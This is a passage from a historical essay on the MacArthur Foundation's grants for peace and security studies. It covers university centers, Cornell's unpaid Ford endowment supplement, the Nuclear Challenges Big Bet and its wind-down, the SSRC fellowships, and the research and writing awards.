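| Indiana | 1989 | none found | $1 million | Center for the Study of Global Change |
| Minnesota | unclear | none found | $1 million | Interdisciplinary Center for the Study of Global Change |
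| Wisconsin | unclear | none found | $1 million | Global Studies Program, active in 2000 |

In the table, "by 1987" or "by 1988" means that the foundation named a center or program in its second grant but not in its first. Maryland, Michigan and Chicago may have organized theirs with MacArthur's first grant, or may already have had one that the grant did not mention. Cornell, Illinois and California certainly had theirs before the first grant.

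Indiana is the clearest case of a center that MacArthur helped to create. Indiana University dates its founding to December 1989, with a MacArthur grant and a long-term commitment from the university. John Lovell, a political scientist, directed it, and Oscar Arias, the former president of Costa Rica, dedicated it the following October. MacArthur Foundation's *Indiana University, Indiana Center on Global Change and World Peace* lists only one grant, of $1 million. The center has continued for three decades after that money ended, but it dropped "World Peace" from its name. It survived as a place to study global issues across departments, which is quite different from what the foundation had paid for.

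Illinois started its program without a founding grant. In 1977 the Ford Foundation invited proposals for new arms control centers. Illinois applied and was turned down, but its faculty went ahead anyway. Lehman (2004), in *Cold War Dilemmas & the Origins of ACDIS*, a history drawn from the program's archives, credits the idea to Arthur Chilton, a nuclear engineer and retired Navy captain. Chilton and two political scientists, Stephen Cohen and Edward Kolodziej, shared the directorship on top of their normal jobs. By 1983 about 150 faculty members were taking part.

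The program then raised more than $1 million in outside money between 1978 and 1986, by Lehman's count, and received four dollars from outside for every dollar of direct university support. It did not have a paid director until 1986, when the physicist Jeremiah Sullivan took the job part-time. MacArthur's $800,000 arrived a year later and provided nearly as much over four years as the program had raised in the previous eight. The grant would have greatly expanded the program, but the program already existed without it.

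The Illinois program did not depend on MacArthur afterwards either. MacArthur Foundation's *University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Program in Arms Control* lists no funding between the 1987 grant and a $75,000 project in 2000. In those years the program moved to larger offices and turned, under Cohen, to the rivalry between India and Pakistan. It had many other donors, including Ford, the Defense Department and several national weapons laboratories. It has since replaced "Disarmament" in its title with "Domestic", keeping its initials.

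### Cornell's endowment and the promise attached to it

Cornell's Peace Studies Program was fourteen years old when it received its first MacArthur grant. Of the programs Ford supported in 1973, it was the only one with "peace" in its name, a word its founders chose deliberately. Its first project was a study of the American air war in Indochina. Opponents of the war conducted the study using open sources, and military academies were still assigning it decades later. Cornell's people were better known for criticizing weapons policy than for making it, and the program never produced a secretary of defense, as Harvard and Stanford did.

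MacArthur supported the program for some 25 years, with a few gaps. The foundation lists about $1.2 million in grants to Cornell for security work between 1984 and 1987. MacArthur Foundation's *Cornell University, Judith Reppy Institute for Peace and Conflict Studies* lists another $4.46 million from 1994 to 2013, for a total of nearly $5.7 million. Most of the money paid for graduate fellowships, research on technology and security, occasional postdoctoral visitors, and seminars.

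Some of the physicists MacArthur supported were also activists. In the mid-1980s, Cornell scientists who thought the Strategic Defense Initiative was unworkable and dangerous worked with colleagues at Illinois to organize a national boycott of research for it. By 1987, more than half the physicists in the top twenty American departments had pledged not to take part in the research. MacArthur's grants include none for the boycott. The closest is a $3,500 grant in 1986 to survey members of the National Academy of Sciences about the plan.

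Cornell also had an endowment from Ford, and its history is the best available evidence of what happens to a funder's conditions after the funder leaves. Matthew Evangelista, who teaches in Cornell's government department, has reconstructed that history from the university's correspondence. Ford's first five-year grant was running out in 1978, and Ford's officers foresaw that universities might lose interest in the subject. They offered Cornell $500,000 if the university would add $250,000. The $750,000 fund would support research, training and publication for ten years, then become a permanent endowment in 1988.

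In its letter of December 1978, Ford also required Cornell to give the program money of its own each year, starting at $30,000, in addition to the income from the fund. The terms for later years were ambiguous, because the payment would rise "as a response to inflation" but in step with the university's operating budget, which could grow at a different rate. Evangelista guesses that, at a time of high inflation, Ford did not want to make Cornell keep up with prices if its budget was growing more slowly. University budgets grew faster than prices, so on either reading the payment should have reached about $150,000 a year or more by 2025.

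Cornell's promised $30,000 a year was worth nearly as much as the $750,000 endowment, since a university that spends a typical 5 percent of an endowment each year would have drawn $37,500 from the fund. By Evangelista's account, Cornell never made the payments. Over some 45 years, at $150,000 a year in 2025 prices, the shortfall comes to between $6 million and $7 million.

When Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted Ford's terms, he also told Bundy that the university would look for additional endowment, in the hope of keeping the yearly yield as large in real terms as it was at the start. Judith Reppy, a member of the program, which is now named after her, came across this commitment and raised it with the administration. In October 1983 a vice president, Robert Barker, drafted a memo in which he described the university as possibly "delinquent" and wrote of the extra endowment, "We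 have not done this." Later attempts, including a letter from Evangelista to a vice provost in 2016, failed.

Evangelista is a party to this dispute, and Cornell's administrators might count the university's contributions differently. The university's center for international studies has given the program some office space and administrative help, though less over time. Barker's memo was about the extra endowment, not the $30,000. Still, he called it "another aspect" of the commitment, which suggests he knew of more than one lapse, and he was writing from the university's side only five years after the agreement.

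Changes at Ford help explain why nobody made Cornell pay. Bundy left the foundation in 1979, within about a year of the agreement, and it later turned to social justice and education in the United States. Evangelista thinks that staff forget old agreements as their interests move on, and that they have little wish to enforce the ones they remember. The obvious penalty, demanding the endowment back, would have hurt the program Ford was trying to protect. The faculty members who lost by the arrangement could only petition their own employer.

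MacArthur's grants probably made the lapse easier to ignore. The program received $100,000 a year from MacArthur starting in 1984 and $200,000 a year starting in 1987, so a missing $30,000 did not force anyone to act. MacArthur was not a party to Ford's agreement and never mentioned it in descriptions of its own Cornell grants. A new funder could have asked what the university already owed the program before adding money, but it would have needed to know that an earlier commitment existed.

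### From nuclear weapons to human security

The end of the Cold War removed the alarm that had brought many foundations into the field. *Foundations In Security*, Pasic's late-1990s survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, cites a finding by Mary Lord, who tracked international grants, that funding for peace and security had fallen while total foundation giving had risen. Pasic cautions that many foundations had begun to count environmental damage, human rights or the growth of democracy as security questions, so some of the apparent decline may reflect grants recorded under other headings.

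MacArthur stayed in the field but changed its focus, merging six program areas into two, one of them called Global Security and Sustainability. Pasic places MacArthur and Ford at the "global security" end of the field, opposite conservative foundations such as Olin and Smith Richardson, which kept the older idea of national security based on military power. Pasic thanks MacArthur's Kennette Benedict for guidance on the survey, so this account partly reflects MacArthur's view of itself.

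MacArthur made the change at universities mainly through a consortium of Minnesota, Stanford and Wisconsin, which it began funding in 1993. The consortium ran summer institutes, workshops and seminars by teleconference, and paid for graduate fellowships and research assistantships. CISAC lists the consortium's four themes as war and peace in historical context, global governance, environmental sustainability and social justice, and the "production, performance, and representation of identities". The first is the closest to what economists and physicists studied in the Golden Age.

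In 2000 the foundation renewed the consortium for three years at $2.98 million, in nearly equal shares. A Wisconsin news release, *Grant boosts study of human security issues* (Hess, 2000), reported that more than 300 graduate students and 100 faculty took part. Leigh Payne, who ran the Wisconsin side, said the members still studied war but wanted to know how and why its conduct had changed. They also worked on poverty and on war crimes against particular ethnic and gender groups. This was close to the broadening of "security" that Walt had warned against in 1991.

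Students did get the contact with other disciplines that MacArthur's planners had wanted in 1984. Kiyoteru Tsutsui, a sociologist at Stanford, said in Stanford University's *MacArthur Foundation renews grant for peace and security studies* (2000) that the consortium had introduced him to qualitative research and that he planned to add a qualitative study to his thesis. Another fellow was a civil engineer. David Holloway, who led the Stanford side, welcomed the move away from nuclear issues and East-West relations.

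The MacArthur Foundation lists no consortium grant to Stanford after 2000, and its *University of Minnesota, Institute of International Studies* lists none to Minnesota. The Minnesota unit carried on. The Minnesota Daily reported that the MacArthur program operated inside the university's Interdisciplinary Center for the Study of Global Change, and the University of Minnesota's *Interdisciplinary Center for the Study of Global Change* still lists that center as a campus-wide body. Chicago's council had also turned toward global issues. The foundation's *University of Chicago, Council for Advanced Studies on Peace and International Cooperation* lists $900,000 in 1994, partly for work on the cultural side of globalization, and $945,000 in 1997 for research and training on human security. It lists no later grants.

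In 2002 MacArthur turned back to weapons and scientists, offering to pay for university posts in which people trained in the natural sciences or engineering would teach and study security policy, if the universities kept the posts after the grants ended. The University of Illinois' *MacArthur Foundation funds three-year $1.35 million grant to ACDIS* names nine recipients: Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Cornell, Maryland, Illinois, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech. Illinois planned up to three new faculty posts. According to Evangelista, many recipients used the money for positions they already had, but Cornell, with its provost's backing, created a new one, shared by Peace Studies and the Department of Science and Technology Studies. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grant for Peace Studies Renewed* reported that Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons, held it. The grant had also created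 a senior research position for George Lewis, an expert on missile defense. Reppy, by then acting director, called the two posts the most important new things the foundation's support had made possible. MacArthur renewed Cornell's grant with $1.86 million, part of an initiative that the newspaper valued at $50 million.

### The Big Bet and the end of nuclear grants

By 2015 the foundation had made more than 1,700 grants in this area, worth over $443 million. It then decided to concentrate its funding on a few "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programs that aimed at transformative change. One of these, Nuclear Challenges, sought to end the production of material usable in nuclear bombs and eliminate existing stockpiles. The foundation wanted the treaties and institutions that restrain nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025, and countries to be committed to a negotiated agreement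 on the material by 2030.

No university center could deliver that, because centers train people and produce analysis, while a treaty depends on governments. MacArthur immediately began ending its support for some older projects. Its 2015 award to Stanford's long-running project on the Asian-Pacific region was explicitly a "tie-off", or final grant, because the foundation was ending its dedicated support for unofficial talks on general security questions.

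The foundation's preferences had already influenced research at Cornell. Reppy and Catherine Kelleher wanted to continue a project on abolishing nuclear weapons, which the Carnegie Corporation had initially funded. By Evangelista's account, MacArthur's staff told them to study stability at low numbers of weapons instead. He dates the exchange to 2015, but the foundation lists the $370,000 grant that seems to have come of it under 2013. The grant's description has a good deal about "strategic stability" and nothing about abolition. Bundy and Wiesner had wanted private money so that researchers would not have to please a government agency, but in this case they had to please a foundation instead. Still, one can defend the staff's judgment that a study of small arsenals was more likely to be useful.

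Under the new strategy, the MacArthur Foundation paid out $100.8 million in 228 grants between 2014 and 2020. The consulting firm ORS Impact evaluated the strategy, and the foundation published the results in February 2021. Grantees had built up a set of credible policy proposals, kept lines of communication open between hostile governments, and contributed to small steps by individual countries. But the number of weapons in the world had hardly changed since 2015, and the restraints on them were considerably weaker. ORS Impact saw no "clear line of sight" from the program's work to its goals within the time allowed. It attributed the deterioration partly to the Trump administration's conduct of foreign policy, which no grantee controlled.

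The foundation warned that treating this as a verdict on the grantees or the nuclear field would be a misuse of the report. That warning is fair, because the evaluation tested whether five years of grants were leading to a particular international agreement. A program can fail that test even if its fellowships and research are good. It would be equally wrong to cite the evaluation as proof that university centers don't work.

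MacArthur nonetheless decided to end its nuclear security funding. Grantees called the exit "a big blow", and Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the program, called 2021 a "bittersweet" year in which they had to give grantees difficult news. By mid-2020 the foundation had a new president, and its lead nuclear program officer had gone to another foundation, so few people inside could argue for the work. MacArthur set aside a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reported that the largest part of the early awards, $9.2 million, went to continuing existing dialogues at six organizations.

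Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated private nuclear security funding at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had been giving roughly $15 million. A new donor, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give about $10 million, so Toma estimated that MacArthur's exit would eventually leave a gap of $5 million a year. Toma, who leads an association of peace and security funders, still predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", because MacArthur's grants had been large, flexible and long, and some of its grantees had few other major supporters. An evaluation that MacArthur published after its final round of grants was somewhat more optimistic. It found that many of the organizations central to the field had made progress in finding new money, though the program had ended when nuclear risks were rising.

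The program made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million over its life, according to the MacArthur Foundation's own history. The separate figures in the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* add up to about $590 million: $460 million over the first three decades, $100 million for the Big Bet and $30 million at the end. By either figure, Ruth Adams's seven years account for a little under a quarter of the total. The average grant grew as the foundation narrowed its aims, from about $260,000 before 2015 to $440,000 during the Big Bet and almost $580,000 in the final round.

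The absence lasted less than three years. In 2026 John Palfrey, the foundation's president, announced a Peace Program that will support the field as a whole instead of a single goal. The foundation plans to make longer-term grants for general operating costs and give recipients more freedom. This is much closer to the 1984 design than to the Big Bet. Palfrey added that the grants do not guarantee indefinite support. The program had not yet hired a director when he announced it.

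### Which arrangements lasted

Stanford offers the clearest comparison, because MacArthur funded work there through renewed grants for about twenty years and then through an endowment. From 2002 to 2018 it made five successive grants, totaling $9.35 million, for training and related research at the center. The 2014 grant supported four to six fellows a year, and the 2018 grant up to four. In 2021, as it was ending its support, the foundation gave $1 million to endow one nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity. If each fellow stays a year, the endowment supports about an eighth as many fellows per year as the 2018 grant could.

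At that price, MacArthur could have endowed four fellows a year forever with $8 million, less than it spent on the renewals. But the renewed grants also paid for a senior mentor, research and media training. An endowment also takes all the money at the beginning, before anyone knows whether the center will use it well or whether the subject will still matter in thirty years. With renewable grants, MacArthur could keep deciding for two decades whether to continue, while its grantees bore the risk that it would stop.

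Endowments have nevertheless lasted best where the universities had to contribute money too. Ford's gifts to Harvard, Stanford and Cornell date from the late 1970s, and all three centers are still operating. At Cornell, the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported continues, even though the university never paid the yearly supplement of $30,000. The supplement depended on the goodwill of every later administration, while the $750,000 endowment did not once it had been received.

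A faculty post falls between the two. The university pays the salary from its regular budget and will rarely abolish a position that somebody holds, so once it takes over the cost from the funder, the change is hard to undo. Before that, however, a university can use the money for a professor it already employs. MacArthur got a new position at Cornell because the provost wanted one. A department can also fill the post with someone in another specialty when the first holder leaves.

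Renewals depended on MacArthur's continued interest, which lasted a long time at Cornell and Stanford. The grants left less behind at Chicago, where MacArthur spent more than $3.1 million on security work between 1984 and 1997. Its record of grants to the council stops after that. Michigan's program received $1.1 million over the first two rounds and does not appear again among the foundation's grants to the university. Money may have reached either campus through another unit, and surviving centers are easier to trace than closed ones, so the contrast with the survivors is suggestive at best.

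Most of the universities that kept their centers had made their own commitments to them. Illinois opened its program without an outside grant, and Indiana pledged long-term support when it accepted MacArthur's. Yet the foundation paid each of the eight universities $200,000 a year, and its grant descriptions don't indicate that it asked the others to match Indiana's pledge.

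## Fellowships run by the Social Science Research Council

The largest grant of the first round went to the Social Science Research Council, which, unlike a university, has no students or professors of its own. It sets up committees of scholars to start work on new subjects and runs fellowship competitions. Its peace and security program lasted, with later funding, until 2000. Worcester (2001), in *Social Science Research Council, 1923-1998*, calls the program the council's largest research program for many years.

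Kenneth Prewitt, the council's president, justified the program with figures showing that scholars who knew a region's languages and politics almost never studied war. Between 1978 and 1983, the council's committee on Africa received 724 fellowship applications, of which seven concerned peace or security. Two of the 340 applications to the Japan committee came close to the subject. Across all the council's regional committees, the share was under one percent.

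The figures probably exaggerate the gap, because students who wanted to write about war might have applied elsewhere, though they had few other places to apply. The council described its new scheme as the first major national competition for research and training fellowships in the subject. Until then, young scholars mostly had to seek support from a particular center.

### How many fellows the grant paid for

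MacArthur's $6.24 million had to cover 34 fellowships a year for five years, 32 for young scholars and two for people in mid-career. If all 34 were new each year, the grant supported 170 people at about $37,000 each. If 34 was the number of fellows funded in any one year, many would have been in the second year of an award, and the grant would have supported far fewer people.

The evidence favors the smaller total. An early award to Mark Boyer, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, was for two years, according to *Award Recipients*, a 1986 notice in the political science journal *PS*. In March 1994 the council's committee chose fifteen new fellows, also for two years. Two groups of fifteen make thirty fellows at a time, close to the 32 that *Physics Today* reported.

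On this reading, the first grant paid for about 80 young scholars and perhaps ten people in mid-career, at roughly $69,000 each, and the $37,000 is the cost of one year of a fellowship. This is not certain, because the 1994 awards came from later money and the program may have shrunk by then. But if the council had given two-year fellowships to 32 new people every year, it would have had only about $18,000 a year per person to cover a stipend, which for some was a postdoctoral salary, as well as training and the council's own costs.

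The council's fellowship program took on fifteen new fellows a year. Harvard's security program, the best-known center in the field, averaged about the same number over its first four decades.

### Who could apply and who chose

By the mid-1990s applicants could be of any nationality and live anywhere. *Announcements*, a 1995 notice in a newsletter for scholars of Africa, lists no requirement of citizenship, residency or nationality. Doctoral students had to have finished everything except the dissertation. Postdoctoral applicants had to be within ten years of their doctorate, though the council occasionally made exceptions for people without one. The council was now advertising to Africa specialists, who had sent it seven relevant applications in five years.

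The 1994 rules also required training that added "a new competence" to the fellow's existing skills and allowed a significant departure from earlier work. They appeared in the council's magazine, *Items*, in the same issue as Heginbotham (1994), *Rethinking International Scholarship*. The new competence did not have to be a second discipline, so a language or a technical subject would presumably have counted if it departed enough from the fellow's earlier work. The requirement probably dates from the start of the program, since a council document of November 1984 already called the awards "research training fellowships".

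The rules did not require fellows to move to another institution. The council had a separate scheme for such moves, which in 1994 offered three to six months at a university or research center to scholars and journalists from sub-Saharan Africa, central and eastern Europe and the non-Russian parts of the former Soviet Union.

A committee of scholars from several disciplines made the final choice. Its first members held very different views. They included McGeorge Bundy, formerly of the Ford Foundation; the economist John Kenneth Galbraith; Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance; Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of deterrence; Richard Falk, a persistent critic of American policy; and Condoleezza Rice and David Holloway, both from Stanford. In 1994 two smaller panels read the applications first, one for dissertations and one for postdoctoral work. Michael MccGwire, a retired British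 naval officer, chaired the dissertation panel, whose members included an anthropologist and a geographer.

At the Harvard and San Diego centers, the university awarded the MacArthur-funded fellowships, so fellows had to suit the institution. The council's fellows had to satisfy only its committee and could stay in departments where nobody else worked on war.

Fellows who stayed put missed the daily company a center gives young scholars and the senior people there who read drafts. The council tried to make up for this with annual conferences, newsletters and an online database. Former fellows could also apply for money to hold small workshops that tested established assumptions about security. One that the council funded in 1993–94, on the changing meaning of state sovereignty, seems to have led to a book edited in 1997 by Sohail Hashmi, one of the workshop's organizers.

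Kennette Benedict recalls that the council's awards were for scholars outside the major universities, and the 1994 list mostly fits her account. Of the fifteen fellows, three were at Harvard, MIT or Stanford, and another three were at Michigan or Berkeley, where MacArthur was also funding security work or had done so. The other nine included scholars at the University of Kansas, a physics institute in Beijing, a research institute in Moscow and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, but also some at Princeton and Columbia, which are major universities too.

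### Wiesner's argument for the young

Benedict and colleagues record that Jerome Wiesner wanted young scholars to ask their elders "rude questions" and expected these scholars to be "the engine of change".

This argument assumes that young scholars think differently from older ones and that older scholars have to respond to them. Many young scholars don't think differently, because a doctoral student usually learns a subject from a supervisor and needs that supervisor's recommendation to get a job. And a professor can ignore a rude question from a student in another department, and even more easily one from an anthropologist at another university.

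The council's design dealt fairly well with the first problem. An independent stipend makes a student less reliant on a supervisor's grants, and the training rule pushed fellows beyond what they had already learned. Most importantly, the committee looked for people who would not otherwise have entered the field. Someone who comes to nuclear strategy from anthropology will ask different questions without needing courage to do so.

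In 1994 Robert Latham, who worked on the program's staff, surveyed its first ten years. According to Worcester, Latham found that the council had made awards in anthropology, economics, geography and psychology, which security studies had seldom drawn on. Many fellows were women, non-white or not American. The fellows studied nationalism, ethnic conflict, the ethics of international relations and the environment, as well as weapons and military policy.

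Worcester does not give the numbers behind Latham's survey, but the 1994 awards give some idea of the proportions.

| Fellow's field | Dissertation | Postdoctoral | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science and international relations | 3 | 4 | Relations between great powers and small states |
| Anthropology | 2 | 0 | Regional identity in Istria, on the Adriatic |
| Physics | 1 | 1 | Inspections under a nuclear test ban |
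| History | 1 | 0 | Ethnic and nationalist ideas in Ecuador |
| Geography | 1 | 0 | Conservation and security in the eastern Caribbean |
| Mixed, or no field given | 0 | 2 | Ethnic conflict in post-communist societies |

Political scientists were still the largest group, at just under half. The list includes no economists or psychologists, although Latham mentioned both disciplines. It also includes no one in mid-career, because by then the scheme offered only dissertation and postdoctoral awards. One of the two physicists, Ram Manikkalingam of MIT, had a project comparing how democracies in the United States, Colombia and Sri Lanka dealt with cultural difference.

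A single year's awards cannot establish a trend, and 1994 was unusual. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed and there was war in the former Yugoslavia, so any committee would have received many proposals about ethnic conflict. Heginbotham also gives a reason to doubt that the change came from young scholars. He argued that scholars tend to mistake their funders' priorities for purely scholarly standards. By 1994, he wrote, funders were moving from the study of particular countries toward themes such as nationalism and the building of markets. The council had by then renamed its awards "Fellowships on Peace and Security in a Changing World", and applicants write their proposals to fit such titles.

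Older scholars were also challenging established ideas about security, in at least one case with help from younger ones. Prewitt was already arguing in 1984, before the council had appointed any fellows, that the idea of security needed broadening. *The Culture of National Security* (1996), probably the most prominent book from the program, argued that norms and a nation's sense of identity, as well as material power, shape its military policy. Its editor, Peter Katzenstein, was a senior professor at Cornell and a member of the committee that chose the fellows. Michael Barnett, who wrote one of the chapters, had held a fellowship.

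The fellows' books varied a good deal. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study how threats become believable. It improved on the Golden Age's main line of work, and its subject was not provocative. Barnett wrote about how Arab states negotiated the norms of their region, Malik Mufti about pan-Arabism and state building in Syria and Iraq, and Lars Schoultz about the history of American policy toward Latin America. These last three books gave the study of conflict the regional knowledge that Prewitt had found missing.

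Some of the 1994 fellows later worked directly on peace and arms control. Li Bin, who had proposed to study test-ban inspections, became one of China's best-known arms control scholars, at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Radha Kumar published a book on the partition of Bosnia, and in 2010 the Indian government chose her as one of its three interlocutors on Kashmir. Manikkalingam advised Sri Lanka's president on peace talks with the Tamil Tigers.

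Others succeeded outside the field. Yasheng Huang teaches at MIT's business school and writes mainly about China's economy. Marc Becker became a historian of indigenous movements in Ecuador. Their fellowships may have supported good scholarship but added little to the number of people working on war. Successful careers are also the easiest to trace, so even this mixed record probably overstates the program's success.

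### Did security studies widen?

Scholars were arguing over the field's boundaries while the council was choosing its early fellows. In his 1991 article on the renaissance of security studies, Stephen Walt welcomed growth within a fairly traditional field. He pointed to better use of history, criticism of the assumption that leaders behave rationally in a crisis, and new work on conventional war and American strategy. He feared that the field would lose its coherence if it took in poverty and pollution, and he thought that grouping such problems with war would make each of them harder to solve. He also distrusted "postmodern" approaches as a distraction from questions that evidence could settle.

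Edward Kolodziej, one of the first directors of the Illinois program, replied to Walt in 1992 with *Renaissance in Security Studies? Caveat Lector!* He thought Walt had mistaken one part of the field, mostly American work on American problems, for the whole. In his view, Walt's definition neglected violence and insecurity within states and pushed aside questions about what ends force ought to serve. He also found Walt's idea of proper social science too narrow and too close to the concerns of policymakers, which would make it difficult for the field to question governments.

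They were closer than the titles suggest. Walt's own suggestions for future research included domestic politics, the power of ideas, the causes of peace, and the links between economics and security. Huang's 1994 project, a study of how trade with Taiwan affects the views of Chinese officials, would fit Walt's list. The main disagreement was over whether something could be a security problem if nobody was threatening or using military force.

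On that point, the 1994 awards mostly matched Kolodziej's view. Judging by their titles, perhaps seven of the fifteen projects fit Walt's definition, and only if one counts Huang's, another on hatred in international politics, and three on ethnic conflict. The other eight included studies of the legal position of Tibetans in Nepal, the Muslim Brotherhood in Egypt, and citizenship in an age of economic globalization. The committee's workshops, as listed by Worcester, followed the same pattern. Only one of about two dozen between 1986 and 1999 was about nuclear weapons, although fear of nuclear war had brought MacArthur into the field.

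But the committee set out to broaden the subject and picked the projects, so a broad list mainly shows that it did what it intended. Walt could reply that the council had paid for good work in anthropology and history and called it security studies. Settling the matter would require knowing whether security scholars read, cited and hired these fellows. Neither man could have known this at the time, because someone who won a dissertation award in 1985 would barely have had time to finish a doctorate and publish a first book before Walt's article appeared.

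Two outside reviewers, with different reasons for their interest, assessed the program a few years later. Steve Smith, a British theorist of international relations sympathetic to newer approaches, wrote in September 1994 that it had done "more than could reasonably be expected" to redefine the field. He thought there was still a long way to go, because the program was working against a very strong tide and considerable institutional interests. If Smith was right, the field had changed much less than the fellowships had.

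Steven Miller reviewed the program's work on military security and technology in March 1995 and thought that over the previous decade it had equaled or exceeded every other institution in the field in the number and quality of its fellows. Miller edited *International Security* at Harvard's center, which competed for the same young people, so his praise deserves some weight. His praise also suggests that the broadening had not driven out traditional work. That same year, the council was funding research on both test-ban inspections and regional identity.

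Most of the other testimony comes from people close to the program. Latham worked for it. Prewitt launched the fellowships and later commissioned Worcester's history of the council. Worcester had been on the council's staff and helped run its Western Europe fellowships in 1994. Worcester's judgment that the program had a "field-defining impact" may be correct, but it is the council's view of its own work.

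The program appears to have widened the pool of people in the field more than it changed the center of the field. It brought in scholars who would probably have studied something else. Few university centers can show the same gain, because they usually choose from people who have already chosen the subject. Where the newcomers influenced traditional security scholars, they seem to have done so mainly by offering new explanations of familiar subjects, such as alliances and military policy. Research on conservation or citizenship made less difference to people who studied war.

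The committee dissolved in 2000. Craig Calhoun, by then the council's president, wrote in his foreword to Worcester's book that the committee had made way for a related effort on the institutions of international cooperation. At fifteen new fellows a year, the council would have chosen a little over 200 people in all. When the program ended, no university had a commitment to meet or a post to fill, and the fellows were already scattered among departments whose members had never thought of themselves as part of the field.

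## Research and writing awards, and grants outside the universities

Most of the council's fellows were academics or hoped to become academics. MacArthur also ran its own competition for individuals, the research and writing awards, which went to journalists, activists and independent analysts as well as professors. Each award funded one project, and winners didn't need a university post. The awards were separate from the MacArthur Fellowships, the so-called genius grants, which nobody can apply for and which aren't tied to a particular project.

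### How the competition worked

The research and writing awards began in 1986 and ended in December 2004. MacArthur Foundation's *$1.9 Million Awarded for MacArthur Research and Writing Grants Competition* (2004) reports a total of 661 grants worth nearly $35 million, or about 35 a year. The average grant, $53,000, would have covered an SSRC fellow for roughly a year and a half. By the last rounds, one person could receive up to $75,000, and two people working together up to $100,000.

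These small grants took up a large part of the foundation's paperwork. If its count of nearly 2,000 grants over the life of the program includes them, they made up about a third of the grants and 6 percent of the money. According to Pasic, individual research and writing received $1.78 million of the $23 million that MacArthur's peace program authorized in 1995. The SSRC's grant, renewed that year, came to about $1.3 million annually, so by then the awards cost somewhat more than the fellowships.

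Applications came from around the world. In 2002 the foundation chose 30 of 463, and in 2004 it chose 26 of 492, or about one in nineteen. It also set the topics. MacArthur Foundation's *More Than $2.3 Million Awarded as Part of Annual Research and Writing* (2002) lists two: migration and refugees, and the effect of technological change on security and sustainability. The final round had the same two. The average award in 2002 was slightly above the limit for a single applicant, so some of the winners must have been pairs.

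MacArthur gave no reason for stopping when it announced the last winners. The work of judging entries may have been a factor, because somebody had to read nearly 500 proposals to give away $1.9 million. That same year the foundation gave the Federation of American Scientists $2.5 million for its general operations. Two years earlier, MacArthur had also begun paying universities to create posts for scientists, another way of bringing people into the field. Some accounts give 2005 as the competition's last year, probably because the last winners were at work then.

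### The complaint about experts

The awards started while people outside the leading universities were complaining about where foundation money went. The Christian Science Monitor reported the complaint in January 1986, along with the Forum Institute's survey of foundation giving. A former foundation official blamed an "elite policymaking mentality" for the large share that went to think-tank experts, and the director of one peace studies program said foundations "are set up to deal with experts".

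Some foundation officers had reached a similar view for a different reason. Fritz Mosher of Carnegie said that after giving so much to scholars, the foundations had to ask who would pay attention to the results. Carnegie then paid *Nuclear Times*, a magazine critical of the weapons industry, to put scholarly research into ordinary language. MacArthur funded two new correspondents at National Public Radio. The Sloan Foundation did the most to address the colleges' complaint, spending half a million dollars a year for six years to train 420 instructors to teach undergraduates, about $7,000 each.

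The program's planners had wanted newcomers from the beginning, and they may have had the competition in mind before the Forum Institute published anything. The awards were therefore not necessarily MacArthur's reply to this criticism, though the dates allow it. They also addressed only part of the complaint. They could support a journalist or an activist with an idea for a book, but not a small college that wanted to hire a teacher. The help that peace studies did get often came from other donors. Joan Kroc, whose family fortune came from McDonald's, gave the University of Notre Dame $6 million for a peace institute, nearly as much as MacArthur's first grant to the SSRC.

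George Lopez, who had estimated that eight in ten peace studies programs had no outside support, later helped to set up that institute. He came to admire the awards, and the MacArthur Foundation quotes him as saying that it was smart to give them to "more than just the same academic stars". He remembers recipients who were journalists, policymakers and activists, including leaders of the nuclear freeze movement. Lopez later received a MacArthur grant himself, and his comments appear in the foundation's own history of its work, so he was unlikely to be harsh. But he had also been one of the people the foundations overlooked, and he praises the awards for reaching beyond the academics whom foundations usually funded.

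### Three people who got money

The best-known winner was Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation analyst. In 1969 he photocopied the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American decisions in Vietnam, and in 1971 he gave them to newspapers. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ellsberg, Daniel* lists one grant, of $40,000 in 1986, for thirteen months' work on "U.S. First Use Threats and the Construction of Instability." First use means using nuclear weapons before the other side does, for example to stop an invasion by non-nuclear forces. The Golden Age theorists had tried to make such threats believable, and Ellsberg's title suggests that he wanted to show how the threats made war more likely.

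His book on the subject took another 31 years, so a funder who checked on him in 1990 would not have found it. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks* lists four books by Ellsberg: two on Vietnam, one on decision-making under uncertainty, and one on nuclear war, *The Doomsday Machine*, from 2017. Hertsgaard's interview about that book, *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*, begins with a memo that Ellsberg read in the White House in 1961. The book draws on what he knew long before the award, and he must have written much of it well after the money ran out. The award may have helped him to organize the material, or to write and speak about it in the meantime.

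Two smaller grants look like the same kind of award, paid through the winner's employer. MacArthur Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* lists $25,250 in 1986 for Tom Stefanick to write about restructuring the Navy on a smaller budget, and $32,250 in 1987 for Thomas Longstreth to study new approaches to conventional arms control in Europe. Stefanick published a book in 1987, *Strategic Antisubmarine Warfare and Naval Strategy*, but it is about hunting submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and he had probably done most of the work before the grant. Longstreth's subject soon became important, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks on conventional forces in March 1989 and signed a treaty in November 1990. A year-long study begun in 1987 would have been finished in time for negotiators to use it.

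None of the three was an academic star, but all were experts. Ellsberg had helped to plan nuclear war, and the other two worked on military policy in Washington. In these cases MacArthur funded people outside the universities who already knew the subject. Three grants out of several hundred are too few to show how typical that was, and there may have been more of Lopez's activists in other years.

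### The Federation of American Scientists

At first, organizations had a harder time getting funding than individuals did. Jerome Wiesner told Physics Today that the foundation left out most activist groups because there were too many of them. This was a fair administrative reason, since choosing a few groups out of hundreds would have taken a lot of staff time and offended the rest. The competition for individuals eased that difficulty because the foundation could announce a topic and a limit and let people apply.

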